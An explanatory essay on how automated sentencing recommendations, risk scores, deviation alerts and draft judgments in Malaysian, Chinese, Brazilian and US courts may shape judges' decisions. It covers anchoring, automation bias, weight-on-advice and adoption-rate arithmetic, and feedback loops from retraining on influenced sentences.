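# Automated sentencing recommendations and draft judgments: when a judge's reference becomes the decision

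## What the systems give a judge, and what counts as deciding

Courts in several countries give judges computer-generated material to consult before deciding a case. The material may be an estimate of how likely a defendant is to reoffend, a proposed prison term, a list of comparable cases, or a complete but unsigned judgment. Court rules almost always describe it as a reference, which the judge may use or ignore. Malaysia, for example, told the UN human rights office that its sentencing software is a "non-binding guideline for judges", according to *Malaysia* (2026), the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's survey of AI in the country's criminal justice system. Critics suspect that such material often determines the outcome anyway, because busy people tend to accept a ready answer.

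Malaysian courts first used the software in February 2020, in Kota Kinabalu, the capital of Sabah state. A 26-year-old man pleaded guilty before Magistrate Jessica Ombou Kakayun to possessing 0.16 grams of methamphetamine, an offence that carries up to five years in prison, a fine of up to 100,000 ringgit, or both. His lawyer, Hamid Ismail, asked for a good-behaviour bond, and the prosecutor wanted a deterrent jail term. The newspaper The Sun reported that the magistrate then opened the program on a large courtroom screen and typed in the weight of the drug and the man's criminal record, occupation, marital status and age. The screen showed nine months' imprisonment with an estimated probability of 52.56%. She asked the man whether he stood by his plea and invited both lawyers to comment on the figure. Neither changed position, and she imposed nine months.

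That was close to a ceremony, with Malaysia's Chief Justice in the room, and the program proposed a term without giving reasons. Other systems also draft the judgment. *AI-assisted sentencing speeds up cases in judicial system* (Yuan, 2019) reports that the High People's Court of Hainan, a Chinese province, introduced one that picks out the key facts of a case, analyses earlier decisions and then writes a judgment. For a judge with a full docket who has the file, a proposed term and finished reasons open side by side, the quickest thing to do is sign.

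Ismail raised the problem in Kota Kinabalu that same day, when he also represented a second defendant. He accepted that the court could choose whether to use AI, but added, "I fear it might affect the court's thinking in sentencing". The magistrate answered that the program would help her decide and that it drew on cases from Sabah and Sarawak between 2014 and 2019. The AI Incident Database, which collects press reports of harm from AI, reproduces the exchange. The program proposed ten months for the second man, and the magistrate gave him twelve. The Star's *As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice* (2022) reports that Ismail was still uneasy two years later, after the pilot had gone nationwide.

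One sentence matched the program's recommendation and the other did not, but this doesn't show whether the magistrate or the program determined either sentence. She had heard both lawyers before she opened the program. She may already have settled on nine months for the first man, or she may have planned on six and increased it after seeing the recommendation. She may have planned on eighteen months for the second man and then reduced it.

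### Four kinds of reference output

*Reference output* here means anything a system gives a judge before the decision. The kinds differ in how much work they leave for the judge.

A *risk score* is a statistical estimate of how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss court. It contains no penalty, so the judge still has to turn a probability into a decision about bail or prison. A *recommended sentence* is a specific penalty or range for the case at hand. Courts in Peninsular Malaysia began to phase in a version of the Sabah program in July 2021. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, that version gives a range instead of a single figure.

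A *list of similar cases* shows what other judges did and leaves the judge to compare those cases with the current one. *中国法院信息化发展报告* (2017), a report on the computerisation of China's courts, describes court software that adds an automatic warning to this kind of search. It prompts the judge to double-check a judgment that differs from earlier ones in similar cases. A *deviation alert* is a warning of this kind, sent to either the judge or a supervisor. Unlike a recommendation, it comes after the judge has a result in mind, and only if that result is unusual.

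A *draft judgment* is a text with reasons, and sometimes an outcome, that a judge can edit and sign. Brazil has several systems that write them. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) describes ASSIS, which prepares drafts from the case file and existing case law at the request of judges of the Rio de Janeiro state court, and Logos, which helps to prepare draft rulings at the Superior Court of Justice. MARIA, which writes summaries and headnotes for opinions at the Supreme Court, intrudes much less on the judge's work. Courts in Shenzhen, China, also use a language model for drafting. A draft that includes an outcome leaves the judge the least to do, since it supplies both the result and the argument for it in the form the court will issue.

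### From guidelines to language models

Judges had structured help with sentencing long before machine learning. Minnesota adopted sentencing guidelines in 1980, and the US federal courts followed in 1987 with a grid that lists the seriousness of the offence down one side and the defendant's criminal history across the top. Each cell gives a range in months. The range bound federal judges until 2005, when the Supreme Court made it advisory in *United States v. Booker*. In the 1980s and 1990s, British Columbia, New South Wales and Scotland instead built *sentencing information systems*, databases in which a judge could enter the features of a case and see the spread of sentences that colleagues had imposed in similar ones. The databases did not recommend a sentence. Parole authorities in Illinois were using statistical prediction even earlier, in the 1930s.

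The Malaysian program combines the database with the guideline by searching past cases and reducing what it finds to a proposal. China has similar tools, including the Xiao Baogong Intelligent Sentencing Prediction System, which the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China* lists among court software. Chen reported in the South China Morning Post in 2022 that, according to China's top court, AI had a role in every verdict in the country. The claim came from the head of the court's own information centre, and "a role" can mean as little as suggesting which statutes to read.

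Ferrari and colleagues call tools of this generation predictive AI. These tools find patterns in historical records and project them onto the next case. Generative AI, which composes new text, reached courts in volume only recently. Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the country's judiciary, lists 157 court AI projects by starting year in its *Mapeamento de IA no Poder Judiciário* (2025). Of these, 128 (81.5%) began in 2024 or 2025. Most use generative models.

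Recommended sentences and draft judgments are harder to check than risk scores. A court can compare risk scores with what defendants later did, at least for those it released. No later event will show that nine months was the right sentence, or that a draft gave the right reasons. The best available check is to compare the output with what other judges did in similar cases, but recommendation programs usually take their figures from such cases already.

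### Anchoring and automation bias

Two psychological effects could turn a reference into a decision without anyone intending it.

*Anchoring* is the tendency to make an estimate closer to a number or position seen earlier, even an irrelevant one. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made it famous in 1974. A judge who sees "nine months", distrusts the program, and thinks the case through from the beginning can still choose a sentence closer to nine months than she would have if she hadn't seen the number.

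*Automation bias* is reliance on a system that leads a person to follow its output when other available information shows it to be wrong, or to miss what the system missed. Suppose a clerk types 1.6 grams instead of 0.16 and the program recommends a longer term. A judge who imposes that term, even though the laboratory report in the file gives the correct weight, has made the first error. The second can occur when the program's form has no field for, say, a defendant's attempts at drug treatment, and a judge who would normally have asked about them doesn't think to. The name comes from research on pilots and cockpit automation, but the idea applies easily to text. Maranhão (2024), in *O uso da Inteligência Artificial Generativa no Poder Judiciário Brasileiro*, a study for the CNJ, lists automation bias among the chief ethical concerns about generated text in courts and cautions that readers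 may trust convincing prose more than its content deserves.

### Two tests of a de facto decision

Under either effect, the judge still decides the case, even if an anchor moves the sentence by two weeks. The stronger charge is that the output was a *de facto decision*, meaning that it fixed the result because the judge formed no independent view or would have signed a different output just as readily. A case can meet one of these tests without meeting the other. Statutes on automated decisions set their own criteria.

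The counterfactual test is whether a different output would have produced a different result. The procedural test is whether the judge formed a view from the file. A judge who reads everything, settles on 18 months, then sees a recommendation of 30 and imposes 27 has formed a view, but the output added nine months. Another judge gives every first offender six months for possession, regardless of the file or the program's output. The program has no influence on him, but he has not judged the case either.

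The counterfactual test needs care because a good judge should respond to good information. If a list of similar cases turns up a binding precedent that both lawyers overlooked, the result should change, but that does not mean the list decided the case. The test should be whether the judge would just as readily have followed an output that the file does not support. An experimenter can check this by showing different judges different outputs for the same file, but a court's records contain only the output the judge saw.

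Appeal courts tend to apply the procedural test because it is the one they can apply. In *Sukerdi bin Damit*, a 2025 case in the High Court at Sandakan summarised by the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, a man appealed against a ten-month sentence for possessing 0.07 grams of methamphetamine, partly on the ground that the ten months recommended by the program were excessive. The court upheld the sentence because the magistrate had applied the right principles and considered everything relevant. According to the summary, the court did not consider what the magistrate would have done if the program had recommended five months.

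Judges seem aware of how easily the procedural test can go wrong. In the survey reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), one US federal judge worried that even when editing the work of human staff, "I'll gloss over some nuance that I would have caught" by doing the work personally, and thought AI multiplied the risk. Another, very concerned about AI in general, could imagine using it to propose alternative conclusions after chambers had reached an answer. That order would protect chambers' first view from the AI's influence and make any later change measurable.

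### Weight on advice

Psychologists who study how people take advice measure its influence with a simple ratio, the *weight on advice*:

weight on advice = (final decision − first view) / (advice − first view)

For the judge who began at 18 months, saw a recommendation of 30 and imposed 27, the weight is (27 − 18) / (30 − 18), or 0.75, which means she moved three quarters of the way to the recommendation. A weight of 0 means the advice had no effect, and a weight of 1 means it replaced the judge's first view. We can also use the weight to answer the counterfactual test roughly. If the same judge had seen a recommendation of 12 months on the same file and given it the same weight, she would have imposed 13.5 months, half the sentence she did impose.

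The weight can be calculated only if somebody records the judge's first view before the advice appears, and courts rarely require this. In the second Kota Kinabalu case, the program proposed ten months and the magistrate gave twelve. If she had twelve in mind from the start, the weight was 0. If she had eighteen in mind, it was (12 − 18) / (10 − 18), again 0.75. An *override*, a decision that departs from the reference output, is therefore weak evidence of independence unless the first view is known.

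The ratio has other limits. It is undefined when the advice equals the judge's first view, and an average can hide differences between judges. A mean of 0.5 could come from judges who all move halfway toward the program's advice, or from a court where half copy it and half ignore it. A high weight is also not necessarily a mistake, since the advice is sometimes better than the judge's first view.

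### Why an adoption rate proves little

Courts and vendors more often have an *adoption rate*, the share of cases in which the final decision matches the reference output. This rate can reach 95% even when judges decide for themselves, because many criminal cases are routine and a program trained on a court's past sentences will often propose what that court would have imposed anyway.

An adoption rate can't be interpreted without the rate of natural agreement, meaning how often judge and program would agree with no contact between them, and nobody publishes that rate. Suppose adoption is 95%. If the two would have agreed in 95 of 100 cases anyway, the judge never gave way. If they would have agreed in 90, the judge gave way in five of the ten disputed cases. If they would have agreed in only 60, the judge gave way in 35 of 40, or 87.5%. In general, the share of disputed cases in which the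 judge gives way is (adoption − natural agreement) / (1 − natural agreement), assuming that the output never drives a judge away from a result they already shared with it.

The adoption rate also depends on what counts as a match. A program that returns a wide range will have a higher rate than one that returns a single figure, even if judges ignore both. Besides the two Kota Kinabalu sentences and *Sukerdi*, the reported Malaysian cases include a 2021 assault in Kuala Lumpur for which the program proposed a fine of 800 to 1,000 ringgit and the court imposed 1,800. Two matches in these four cases make an adoption rate of 50%, but the sample is too small to show much about Malaysian magistrates.

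### How many judges use these tools

The best figures on use come from the United States and cover AI research and writing tools. In December 2025, Jaitley and colleagues, a group centred on Northwestern University, emailed a survey to a stratified random sample of 502 of the 1,738 federal bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, and 112 (22.3%) responded. Of those, 61.6% had used at least one of the listed AI tools in their work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. The sampling error is about nine percentage points either way. The low response rate adds an unknown amount of error, because judges with strong feelings about AI may have been more or less likely to answer.

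Few judges used AI for tasks close to the decision. Among the 110 who answered a question about tasks, 30.0% used it for legal research, 4.5% to inform decisions, and 1.8% to draft documents filed in cases. Another 1.8% (two judges) ticked "make decisions". The overall level of use is also somewhat uncertain, because 51% chose "I don't use AI in my work" but fifteen of them had just reported using one of the tools at least occasionally. The judges could also report only what they knew about their law clerks' use, and a few said they did not know.

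The survey is also limited as evidence about sentencing. It listed chatbots and legal research products but no risk scores, so a judge who reads a score in every bail file but never opens ChatGPT could count as a non-user. Bankruptcy judges, who pass no criminal sentences, gave 31 of the 112 responses, and 32.2% of them reported daily or weekly use, compared with 13.9% of district judges, who sentence federal felons. The survey did not sample state judges, who handle most American criminal cases. *Judicial use of generative AI*, from the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), includes some state judges, but it rests on 13 interviews and can't be used to estimate a rate.

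Brazil offers the nearest comparison. In May and June 2024 the CNJ invited every active judge and court employee to answer a questionnaire, and 1,681 judges (9.1%) did. Maranhão reports that 49.4% of them had used generative AI, private use included. About a third of those users, or a sixth of all the judges who replied, had used it in their professional work, and most users did so rarely or occasionally. Judges curious about chatbots are more likely to answer a questionnaire about them at any age, so selection bias is a problem, although Maranhão argues that it is not because the respondents resemble the whole judiciary in age and gender. The figures are also older than most of the projects in the CNJ's count, so they probably understate present use.

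Most of the Brazilian respondents who used the tools had not told their colleagues or superiors. A judge who edits a clerk's draft may therefore be reviewing machine-generated text without knowing it.

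## Recommended sentences: how they are calculated and how they reach the judge

A judge can also receive a program's recommended sentence without knowing where it came from. In China, prosecutors as well as courts use sentencing software. A prosecutor can take the software's figure, propose it to the defendant in plea talks and write it into a formal recommendation, which the court should then generally adopt. The program's influence therefore depends on several people besides the judge, and on the choices programmers made when they turned the sentencing rules into arithmetic.

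### From the case file to a number

Chinese criminal law sets wide sentencing ranges. Rape, for example, carries three to ten years, and more in aggravated cases. For a long time judges chose terms within these ranges largely from experience, and similar crimes drew very different sentences. The Supreme People's Court responded by issuing numerical guidelines. Peng Yali's *量刑指导意见的司法实践与重构*, a study of how courts apply the guidelines to theft, dates their full roll-out to 2010. The current version took effect in July 2021. The court issued it jointly with the Supreme People's Procuratorate, which heads the prosecution service, and it covers 23 common offences, including robbery and dangerous driving, as Luo (2021) reported for the Xinhua news agency.

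Under the guidelines, a judge picks a *starting point* for the basic form of the offence. The judge then adds months for further harm, such as a second victim, to get the *baseline*, and raises or lowers the baseline by a percentage for circumstances such as a confession. Provinces adopt more detailed rules. The Zhengzhou Evening News (2014) described Henan province's rules for intentional injury.

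Suppose a man in Henan attacks three people and confesses. He injures the first by especially cruel means, leaving a grade-six disability. The second suffers a serious injury and the third a light one. The calculation could run as follows, using the national guidelines' discount of up to 20% for a confession.

| Step | What the rules allow | Value chosen here |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point, first victim | 120 to 156 months | 144 |
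| Second victim, serious injury | add 12 to 24 | +18 |
| Third victim, light injury | add 3 to 6 | +4 |
| Baseline | 135 to 186 | 166 |
| Confession | subtract 0 to 20% | −20% |
| Result | 108 to 186 | about 133 |

The man gets 133 months, or eleven years and one month. The rules fixed none of the four values used to calculate this term. Choosing the lowest value at every step gives nine years, and choosing the highest gives fifteen and a half. The criminal code narrows that range by setting a minimum of ten years for this form of the offence and a maximum of fifteen for an ordinary fixed term. A judge who follows the rules can therefore reach any fixed term the code already allowed.

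Sentencing software uses past judgments to calculate a specific recommendation. The simplest version works like a lookup table. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, a judge in a drunk-driving case selects factors such as blood alcohol level and the damage caused, and the program displays the average sentence in similar cases.

Circumstances combine in so many ways, though, that there are often too few matching cases to average. Bai Jianjun (2016), in *基于法官集体经验的量刑预测研究*, studied more than 140,000 judgments for causing a traffic casualty. The law specifies how each circumstance should affect the sentence on its own, but not how to sentence a defendant who, say, was fully responsible for the crash, caused one death and surrendered voluntarily. Bai counted over 200,000 possible combinations, of which more than 8,000 occurred in the sample. Those that occurred had an average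 of fewer than twenty judgments each, and the rare ones must have had far fewer. A statistical model avoids this problem by estimating a weight for each circumstance across all the cases, then applying those weights to a combination that may never have come up before.

Bai's measure of how determinate the sentences were rose from 30.5% to 51.1% when he narrowed the discretion attached to each circumstance, and to 73.4% when he also controlled the spread of the sample. He presents the resulting model as the judges' collective experience, which could guide later sentences. That is a fair description of the typical sentences in the model, but some of the gain in predictability came from restricting variation that judges had actually shown, and they may have had good reasons for their unusual sentences.

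The model also reproduces any flaws in the judgments it learned from. Peng found that in theft cases mitigating circumstances moved prison terms less than aggravating ones did. A program that learns its weights from those cases will repeat the imbalance. In *量刑的实践及其未来走向*, Zhou Guangquan (2020) criticises practitioners for adding to the term with each aggravating circumstance, when culpability for the offence should cap it. Software that adds months for every box ticked on a form makes this practice automatic.

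Developers draw mainly on the national database of published judgments, whose coverage is also uneven. In 2020 it held about 83% of the criminal judgments from Beijing's courts but only 40% of those from Tibet's. Many judgments list the circumstances without giving the weight the judge assigned to each, and a judge who was influenced by something not on the official list may not have mentioned it.

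### What is documented about the main systems

*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in China's Criminal Justice System* (Guo and Yang, 2025) reports that Chinese scholars discussed computer sentencing in the 1980s and that developers completed a first system in 1993. A district court in Zibo, Shandong province, introduced sentencing software in 2006. Most systems now in use date from the "smart court" programme of the past decade.

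The best-described tool is Xiao Baogong, a commercial product whose name means "Little Judge Bao", after a medieval official famous for his honesty. The Oxford Institute lists Xiao Baogong and Little Judge Bao as separate tools, but they appear to be the same. The user selects the place of trial and the offence, then the facts, then the aggravating and mitigating circumstances, and the program returns a table. One sample table starts from a range of 66 to 69 months and adds a month because the sum of money was large. The guidelines allowed a reduction of 0% to 60% for the mitigating circumstances. The program applied the full 60%, which gave a recommended sentence of 27 to 28 months.

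Without the reduction, the recommended sentence would have been 67 to 70 months, so that percentage alone took off more than three years. The user can change the percentage, and a careful judge would check it first, though a judge in a hurry might look only at the final figure. The company says that the program uses only factors from the official guidelines and leaves out gender and social status. A district procuratorate in Guangdong has used the program since 2022, but the Oxford Institute found little public detail on which courts use it and for what kinds of case.

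Shanghai's High People's Court and the speech-recognition company iFlytek built the 206 system. More than 400 officials from the courts, the procuratorate and the police advised about 300 of the company's staff on the legal standards to build in. The system began mainly as a way to stop cases from going forward with required evidence missing. It also extracts the statutory penalty, the baseline, the final sentence and the circumstances from case documents, and learns from these to predict sentences. The system is now in its fourth version, and iFlytek has supplied similar ones to several other provinces.

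Wu and Lin report in *When Algorithms Meet Justice* that the 206 system considers over 50 variables, including the suspect's employment history and whether the victim has forgiven the offender. Forgiveness is an accepted ground for leniency in China, but employment history is more problematic. If judges have been harder on the unemployed in the past, including this variable will make the system's predictions more accurate, and its recommendations will repeat the judges' prejudice.

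Much less is public about Rui Judge ("wise judge"), the system used in the Beijing courts. Guo and Yang, who translate the name as "Smart Judge", list it among court platforms that typically combine similar-case search, sentencing reference and document drafting. Their account shows that Beijing's judges have such a tool, but not how much they rely on it.

### The prosecutor's recommendation

In 2018 China wrote into law a system of leniency for defendants who admit guilt and accept punishment. According to Wu and Lin, it covers 87% of criminal cases. The prosecutor must propose a penalty, including whether to suspend it, and the defendant normally signs a statement accepting it in the presence of a defence lawyer or duty lawyer. Some prosecutors use the software when discussing a plea with the defendant. In the kind of exchange Wu and Lin describe, the prosecutor shows the defendant a predicted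 sentence of three to five years and offers to recommend the lower end in return for a plea.

Here the program affects the defendant before any judge has opened the file. Defence lawyers have no access to the 206 system and often don't know that a prosecutor has used it. Suppose courts normally give two to four years for the offence, but the system shows three to five. A defendant who accepts three years will think he has received the minimum, but three years is the middle of the normal range.

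The recommendation then goes to court, under rules reproduced in International Bridges to Justice's *A Training Manual for the Duty Lawyers' Scheme in China* (2022). Under Article 201 of the Criminal Procedure Law, the court "generally should" adopt the charge and the recommended sentence. It need not do so if, for example, the conduct was not a crime or the defendant pleaded guilty against his will. If the judge finds the recommended sentence "obviously improper", or the defence objects to it, the prosecutor may revise it. The court sets its own sentence if the prosecutor does not revise the recommendation, or if the revised one is still obviously improper.

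The Supreme People's Court tells judges to assess whether a recommended sentence is improper by considering the facts, the plea, the statutory range and the penalties in similar cases. If a program derived the recommendation from similar cases and the judge searches the same database to test it, the check is circular and the recommendation will nearly always pass.

Zhou argues that judges should be more active. He rejects the idea that an agreement between prosecutor and defendant binds the court, and says that judges may change a recommendation when a lawyer raises a reasoned objection. He also denies that a high adoption rate shows that sentencing is accurate.

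The adoption rate can also include cases in which the prosecutor gave way to the judge. Xinhua's *China's procuratorates optimize sentencing suggestions for guilty pleas* (2021) reports that the Supreme People's Procuratorate issued a guideline in 2021 that includes a procedure for adjusting recommendations when the court disagrees. If a judge objects to 18 months and the prosecutor changes the recommendation to 12, the judgment will match the final recommendation, and a statistician who compares only those two documents will count an adoption.

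### The Shanghai figures

*Access to technology, access to justice* (2025), Wu and Lin's journal article on the 206 system, uses data from Shanghai's procuratorate. Judges accepted 75.8% of the recommendations that prosecutors had prepared with AI support and 65.6% of those prepared without it. Cases with AI support also took 23% less time.

The software learns from past judgments, and Guo and Yang describe the purpose of such tools as bringing recommendations closer to the judge's eventual sentence. If the tools succeed, judges accept more recommendations because prosecutors are recommending sentences closer to those the judges would have given anyway. This explains the figures at least as well as judges deferring to the computer does.

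Case selection could also produce the gap. Suppose that AI support makes no difference, and that judges accept 80% of recommendations in routine cases and 50% in difficult ones. If 86% of the AI-supported cases and 52% of the other cases are routine, the acceptance rates are exactly 75.8% and 65.6%. A smaller difference in routine shares would be enough if acceptance rates differed more between routine and difficult cases. With rates of 90% and 40%, for example, routine shares of 71.6% and 51.2% produce the same gap. Routine cases also finish sooner, so the same imbalance could explain some of the time saved.

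Wu and Lin's summary gives the rates but not the number of cases or the mix of offences, so it can't rule this out. A convincing test would be to use the software for a random half of incoming cases and compare the two halves. Both Shanghai rates are also oddly low for China, where judges in the cities that piloted the plea system between 2016 and 2018 followed more than 90% of recommendations. Perhaps the Shanghai rates are based on a stricter definition of acceptance, or on harder cases.

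Wu and Lin's fieldwork is more direct evidence of influence, though on prosecutors rather than judges. They found that prosecutors who saw the program's figure first had great difficulty departing from it, even when the facts of the case called for a different sentence. They also found that the software made it easier for both prosecutors and judges to blame the algorithm or its developer when a sentence goes wrong. The fieldwork doesn't measure how much the figure influenced anyone.

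How much of that influence reaches the sentence depends on whether the judge forms an independent view. Suppose a prosecutor who would have recommended 30 months sees the program's figure of 40, gives it a weight of 0.5 and recommends 35. A judge who simply adopts the recommendation will impose 35 months. A judge who had also arrived at 30 and gives the prosecutor's figure the same weight will impose 32.5, which retains only a quarter of the program's ten-month difference. Wu and Lin suggest that judges should form an initial opinion before consulting AI. In a plea case, this would help only if the judge also did so before reading the prosecutor's recommendation.

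### Why judges adopt recommendations

In a much larger study, *Bindingness or Determinacy* (2026), Lin and Li examined 32,916 drunk-driving judgments. They asked whether prosecutors' recommendations settle sentences in advance and, if so, whether this is because the 2018 law tells courts to adopt them or because prosecutors now ask for exact terms, as 2019 guidance says they generally should.

The two explanations predict different patterns. If the law is responsible, adoption should rise when it takes effect. If exactness is responsible, judges should stay closer to a recommendation of two months than to one of one to three months, and closer to either than to a general request for punishment. Lin and Li used an event study, which looks for a change around a date, and analysis of variance, which tests whether group averages differ by more than chance. They also used propensity score matching,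 which compares cases with similar recorded characteristics, and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether paired values differ consistently in one direction.

Lin and Li conclude that recommendations predetermine sentences. The law's binding force explained little of this, since judges adopted recommendations at extremely high rates both before and after 2018. The form of the recommendation mattered more. General requests, ranges and exact terms had significantly different effects on the sentence, even after they controlled for other factors. Their explanation is that prosecutors and judges had gradually come to agree on the appropriate sentence for a given type of case, and that an exact figure then acted as an anchor.

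If judges already adopted 95% of recommendations before the 2018 law, a duty to adopt them could raise that rate by at most five percentage points. The study therefore shows that the law did not create the habit of adopting recommendations, but it can't show how judges would behave if the law changed back.

Natural agreement is also likely to be high in drunk-driving cases, because the offence normally carries at most six months' detention and a blood test supplies the main fact. Comparing exact terms with ranges partly avoids this problem by matching similar cases, but it can only match them on what the judgments record. If prosecutors tend to name an exact term when they already know what the judge will do, the comparison will overstate the effect of exact terms.

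Lin and Li studied prosecutors' recommendations in general, whether or not software had produced them. Their result still matters for software design because a program can produce an exact number as easily as a range, and if they are right, the exact number will leave the judge less discretion.

### What it costs to depart

A recommendation made before the decision can only influence the judge towards a particular sentence. Some Chinese courts also use software that responds when the judge chooses a different one. The High People's Court of Jiangsu province has a platform that reads the case file, predicts a sentence and calculates how far the actual sentence deviates from it. If the deviation exceeds a fixed threshold, the platform issues a warning.

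Suppose the prediction is 24 months, the judge wants 30, and the threshold is 20%. A sentence of 30 months is 25% above the prediction and triggers the warning, while 28 months is about 17% above and does not. A judge with forty other files to finish may settle for 28. The warning has then changed the sentence, though nobody ordered a change, and supervisors will see no departure. If judges do this often, court records should show a cluster of sentences just inside the threshold.

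*Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, by the legal scholar Jiajun Luo, reports from fieldwork and documents that a judge who deviates from the recommendation, as by holding to 30 months, must justify this to the court's leadership before proceeding. Some platforms propose a correction automatically. Judges must also search for similar cases before they rule, and internal court authorities, rather than the law, often define what counts as similar. One provincial high court described the change to Luo as a move "from person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person".

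Career incentives also encourage judges to follow the recommendation. Guo and Yang describe a system in Jiangsu that tracks the number and quality of each prosecutor's cases and generates performance results for use in promotions and rewards. Chinese courts likewise use digital case data to evaluate judges. A judge who gives less than the predicted sentence may also be suspected of taking a bribe. A judge who agrees with the program avoids that suspicion, does not have to write a memorandum, and can blame the program if the sentence later proves wrong.

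These burdens make it reasonable for judges to conform even if they think the program is poor. This differs from anchoring and automation bias, because the judge may know what sentence the case deserves. It also differs from a free choice to take good advice. Luo does not report how often judges change a sentence after a warning, so the size of the effect is unknown. The courts could measure it, because a platform that checks drafts has to process the sentence the judge first planned, and the published judgment contains the sentence imposed. From these and the prediction, they could calculate the weight on advice in every case that triggered a warning.

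### The case for deviation alerts

Supporters of alerts object to a real injustice, in which two people who commit the same crime in the same way serve three years and seven years because they drew different judges. Corruption is also hard to detect where a judge can change a sentence by years and give almost no reasons. An alert can catch a typing error or an overlooked circumstance. Because it comes after the judge has chosen a sentence, it interferes less with the judge's first assessment than a recommended sentence at the top of the file would.

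There is some evidence that information about past sentences helps to even out sentencing. Cai Xilei (2023), in *量刑信息系统建构的域外经验与中国方案*, reviews sentencing information systems in Canada, Australia, England, the Netherlands, Japan and elsewhere and concludes that they all had this effect. Cai recommends that China keep its guidelines as the main framework and supplement them with such a system.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared the sentences of GPT, Gemini and Claude with those of 123 retired judges in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges'. Low variation is an advantage only if the sentences are also right, since a program that gave everyone five years would show no variation at all. The study measured accuracy against the judges' average, which assumes that the judges were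 right on average.

The case of Zhao Chunhua, who ran a balloon-shooting stall in a park, shows the trouble with uniformity. The trial court applied the firearms rules to her toy guns and sentenced her to three and a half years for illegal possession. The court followed the rules, but many people found the result absurd. An alert system that compared her case with other gun-possession convictions would have treated that sentence as normal and flagged a more lenient one.

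Alerts are easier to defend when judges must give a reason for departing from the recommendation and a good reason is enough to proceed. A judge who writes "the guns were toys" should not need a superior's approval. In the Chinese arrangement that Luo describes, the explanation goes to the people who manage the judge's career, which makes it hard to separate a check on consistency from a means of control.

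### How the program creates its own consensus

Consistency also becomes harder to interpret once courts have used a program for a while. Suppose five judges would give the same offender 12, 18, 24, 30 and 36 months. If the program recommends the average, 24, and each judge gives it a weight of 0.5, they will impose 18, 21, 24, 27 and 30 months. The gap between the most lenient judge and the harshest falls from 24 months to 12.

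In general, when every judge gives the same recommendation the same weight *w*, the weight-on-advice formula rearranges to:

final sentence = (1 − *w*) × first view + *w* × recommendation

The recommendation is the same for every judge, so if each gives it weight *w*, differences between judges shrink to (1 − *w*) of their former size. With a weight of 0.5, they halve. They shrink less if the judges with the most unusual views ignore the program.

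The developers then retrain the program on the new sentences. The average gap between its recommendations and the judges' sentences has halved, from 7.2 months to 3.6, because the judges moved their sentences closer to the recommendations. This makes the program look twice as accurate, although it has learned nothing new about sentencing. The records don't show what sentences the judges would have given without it.

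If each judge's first view stays the same, the gap remains at 12 months in every later round. But judges learn what is normal partly from the sentences around them. If their first views come to match the sentences they last imposed, the gap falls to six months in the next round and three in the one after. A new judge who looks up similar cases will then see what looks like firm agreement among colleagues.

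Mistakes can persist in the same way. Suppose the program had initially recommended 30 months, six more than the judges' average. With a weight of 0.5, the average sentence becomes 27 months, and the retrained program recommends 27. If the judges still start from an average of 24, the next average is 25.5 and the error gradually shrinks. If they have come to regard 27 as normal, the average stays at 27, and three months of the original error remain.

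Alerts can reinforce this. A warning system could, for instance, define an unusual sentence as one more than two standard deviations from the average of past sentences. Among the original five sentences, 36 months is 1.4 standard deviations from the average and draws no warning. After one round, the spread has halved, so the same 36 months is 2.8 standard deviations away, and the judge has to explain a sentence that was ordinary before the court used the program. Jiangsu's fixed threshold avoids this problem, although the system's predictions can still drift with the data.

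These are calculations, not observations. A court could test whether the loop operates in practice by withholding the recommendation in a random sample of cases and retraining the program only on those. In China, it is especially easy to lose track of where the figure came from, because many judgments in plea cases state only that the prosecutor's recommendation is appropriate. If software produced that recommendation, its output goes back into the database as a judge's sentence.

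### The pilot in Sabah and Sarawak

The Malaysian program in the Kota Kinabalu cases works similarly, but magistrates there face less pressure to agree with it. Sabah and Sarawak, the two Malaysian states on Borneo, had no rule like China's that courts should generally adopt a recommendation, and accounts of the pilot mention no deviation alerts. Mohanakrishnan (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in M’sian courts sends shivers*, reported that the Federal Court's registrar called the tool a "quick guide and reference" when the courts of Peninsular Malaysia were preparing to use it in 2021.

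The Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think tank, analysed rape and drug possession cases from the pilot and found that judges had followed the recommendation in a third of them. Reuters reported this figure in *As courts test AI sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice* (2022) but did not give the number of cases. Some judges went below the recommendation because of mitigating factors, while others went above it because they thought it too weak a deterrent.

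That is far below the Chinese rates, and it counts against the idea that judges will always follow a recommended sentence. The comparison is rough because a Chinese recommendation has usually passed through a prosecutor and a plea agreement before the judge sees it, whereas the Malaysian one comes straight from the program. A judge who departs from the recommendation may also still have been influenced by it.

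In the second Kota Kinabalu case, the defendant, Denis, had 0.01 grams of methamphetamine. The magistrate raised the recommended sentence from ten months to twelve to send a message to him and to would-be offenders. According to the Oxford Institute's survey of Malaysia, the High Court later reduced the sentence without explanation. The magistrate exercised some judgment of her own, but she expressed it as an addition to the program's figure.

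Hamid Ismail, who defended both men that day, told Reuters that "the AI acts like a senior judge" and that young magistrates may accept its answer without question. Nobody has tested this, though courts could easily record a magistrate's experience next to each departure from the recommendation. The University of Sydney's *Exploring AI in criminal justice* (2025) describes a project in which researchers are interviewing Malaysian judges and magistrates because little is known about how they view the tool.

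The Khazanah institute criticised the program's five years of training data as limited. The data have an accidental advantage because they end before magistrates first used the program, so they contain no sentences that it had influenced. They will lose this advantage if the program's developer, the state-owned company Sarawak Information Systems, adds newer cases. The company had already removed race from the algorithm in response to fears of bias.

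How widely courts use the program is less clear than the announcements suggest. Courts in Kuala Lumpur, on the peninsula, began using it in 2021 for 20 types of crime. Yet in December 2025 Chief Justice Wan Ahmad Farid Wan Salleh said the judiciary was still exploring AI sentencing guidelines for the peninsula, while magistrates and Sessions Court judges in Sabah and Sarawak were already using the tool, according to the Malay Mail (2025). He gave two examples of why a human must decide: a thief facing an eleventh charge, and a person who steals to feed a hungry baby. The program asks for previous convictions, so it can take some account of the thief's record, but none of its reported inputs would show that the second person stole to feed a baby.

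## Anchoring: how a number on the page shifts a sentence

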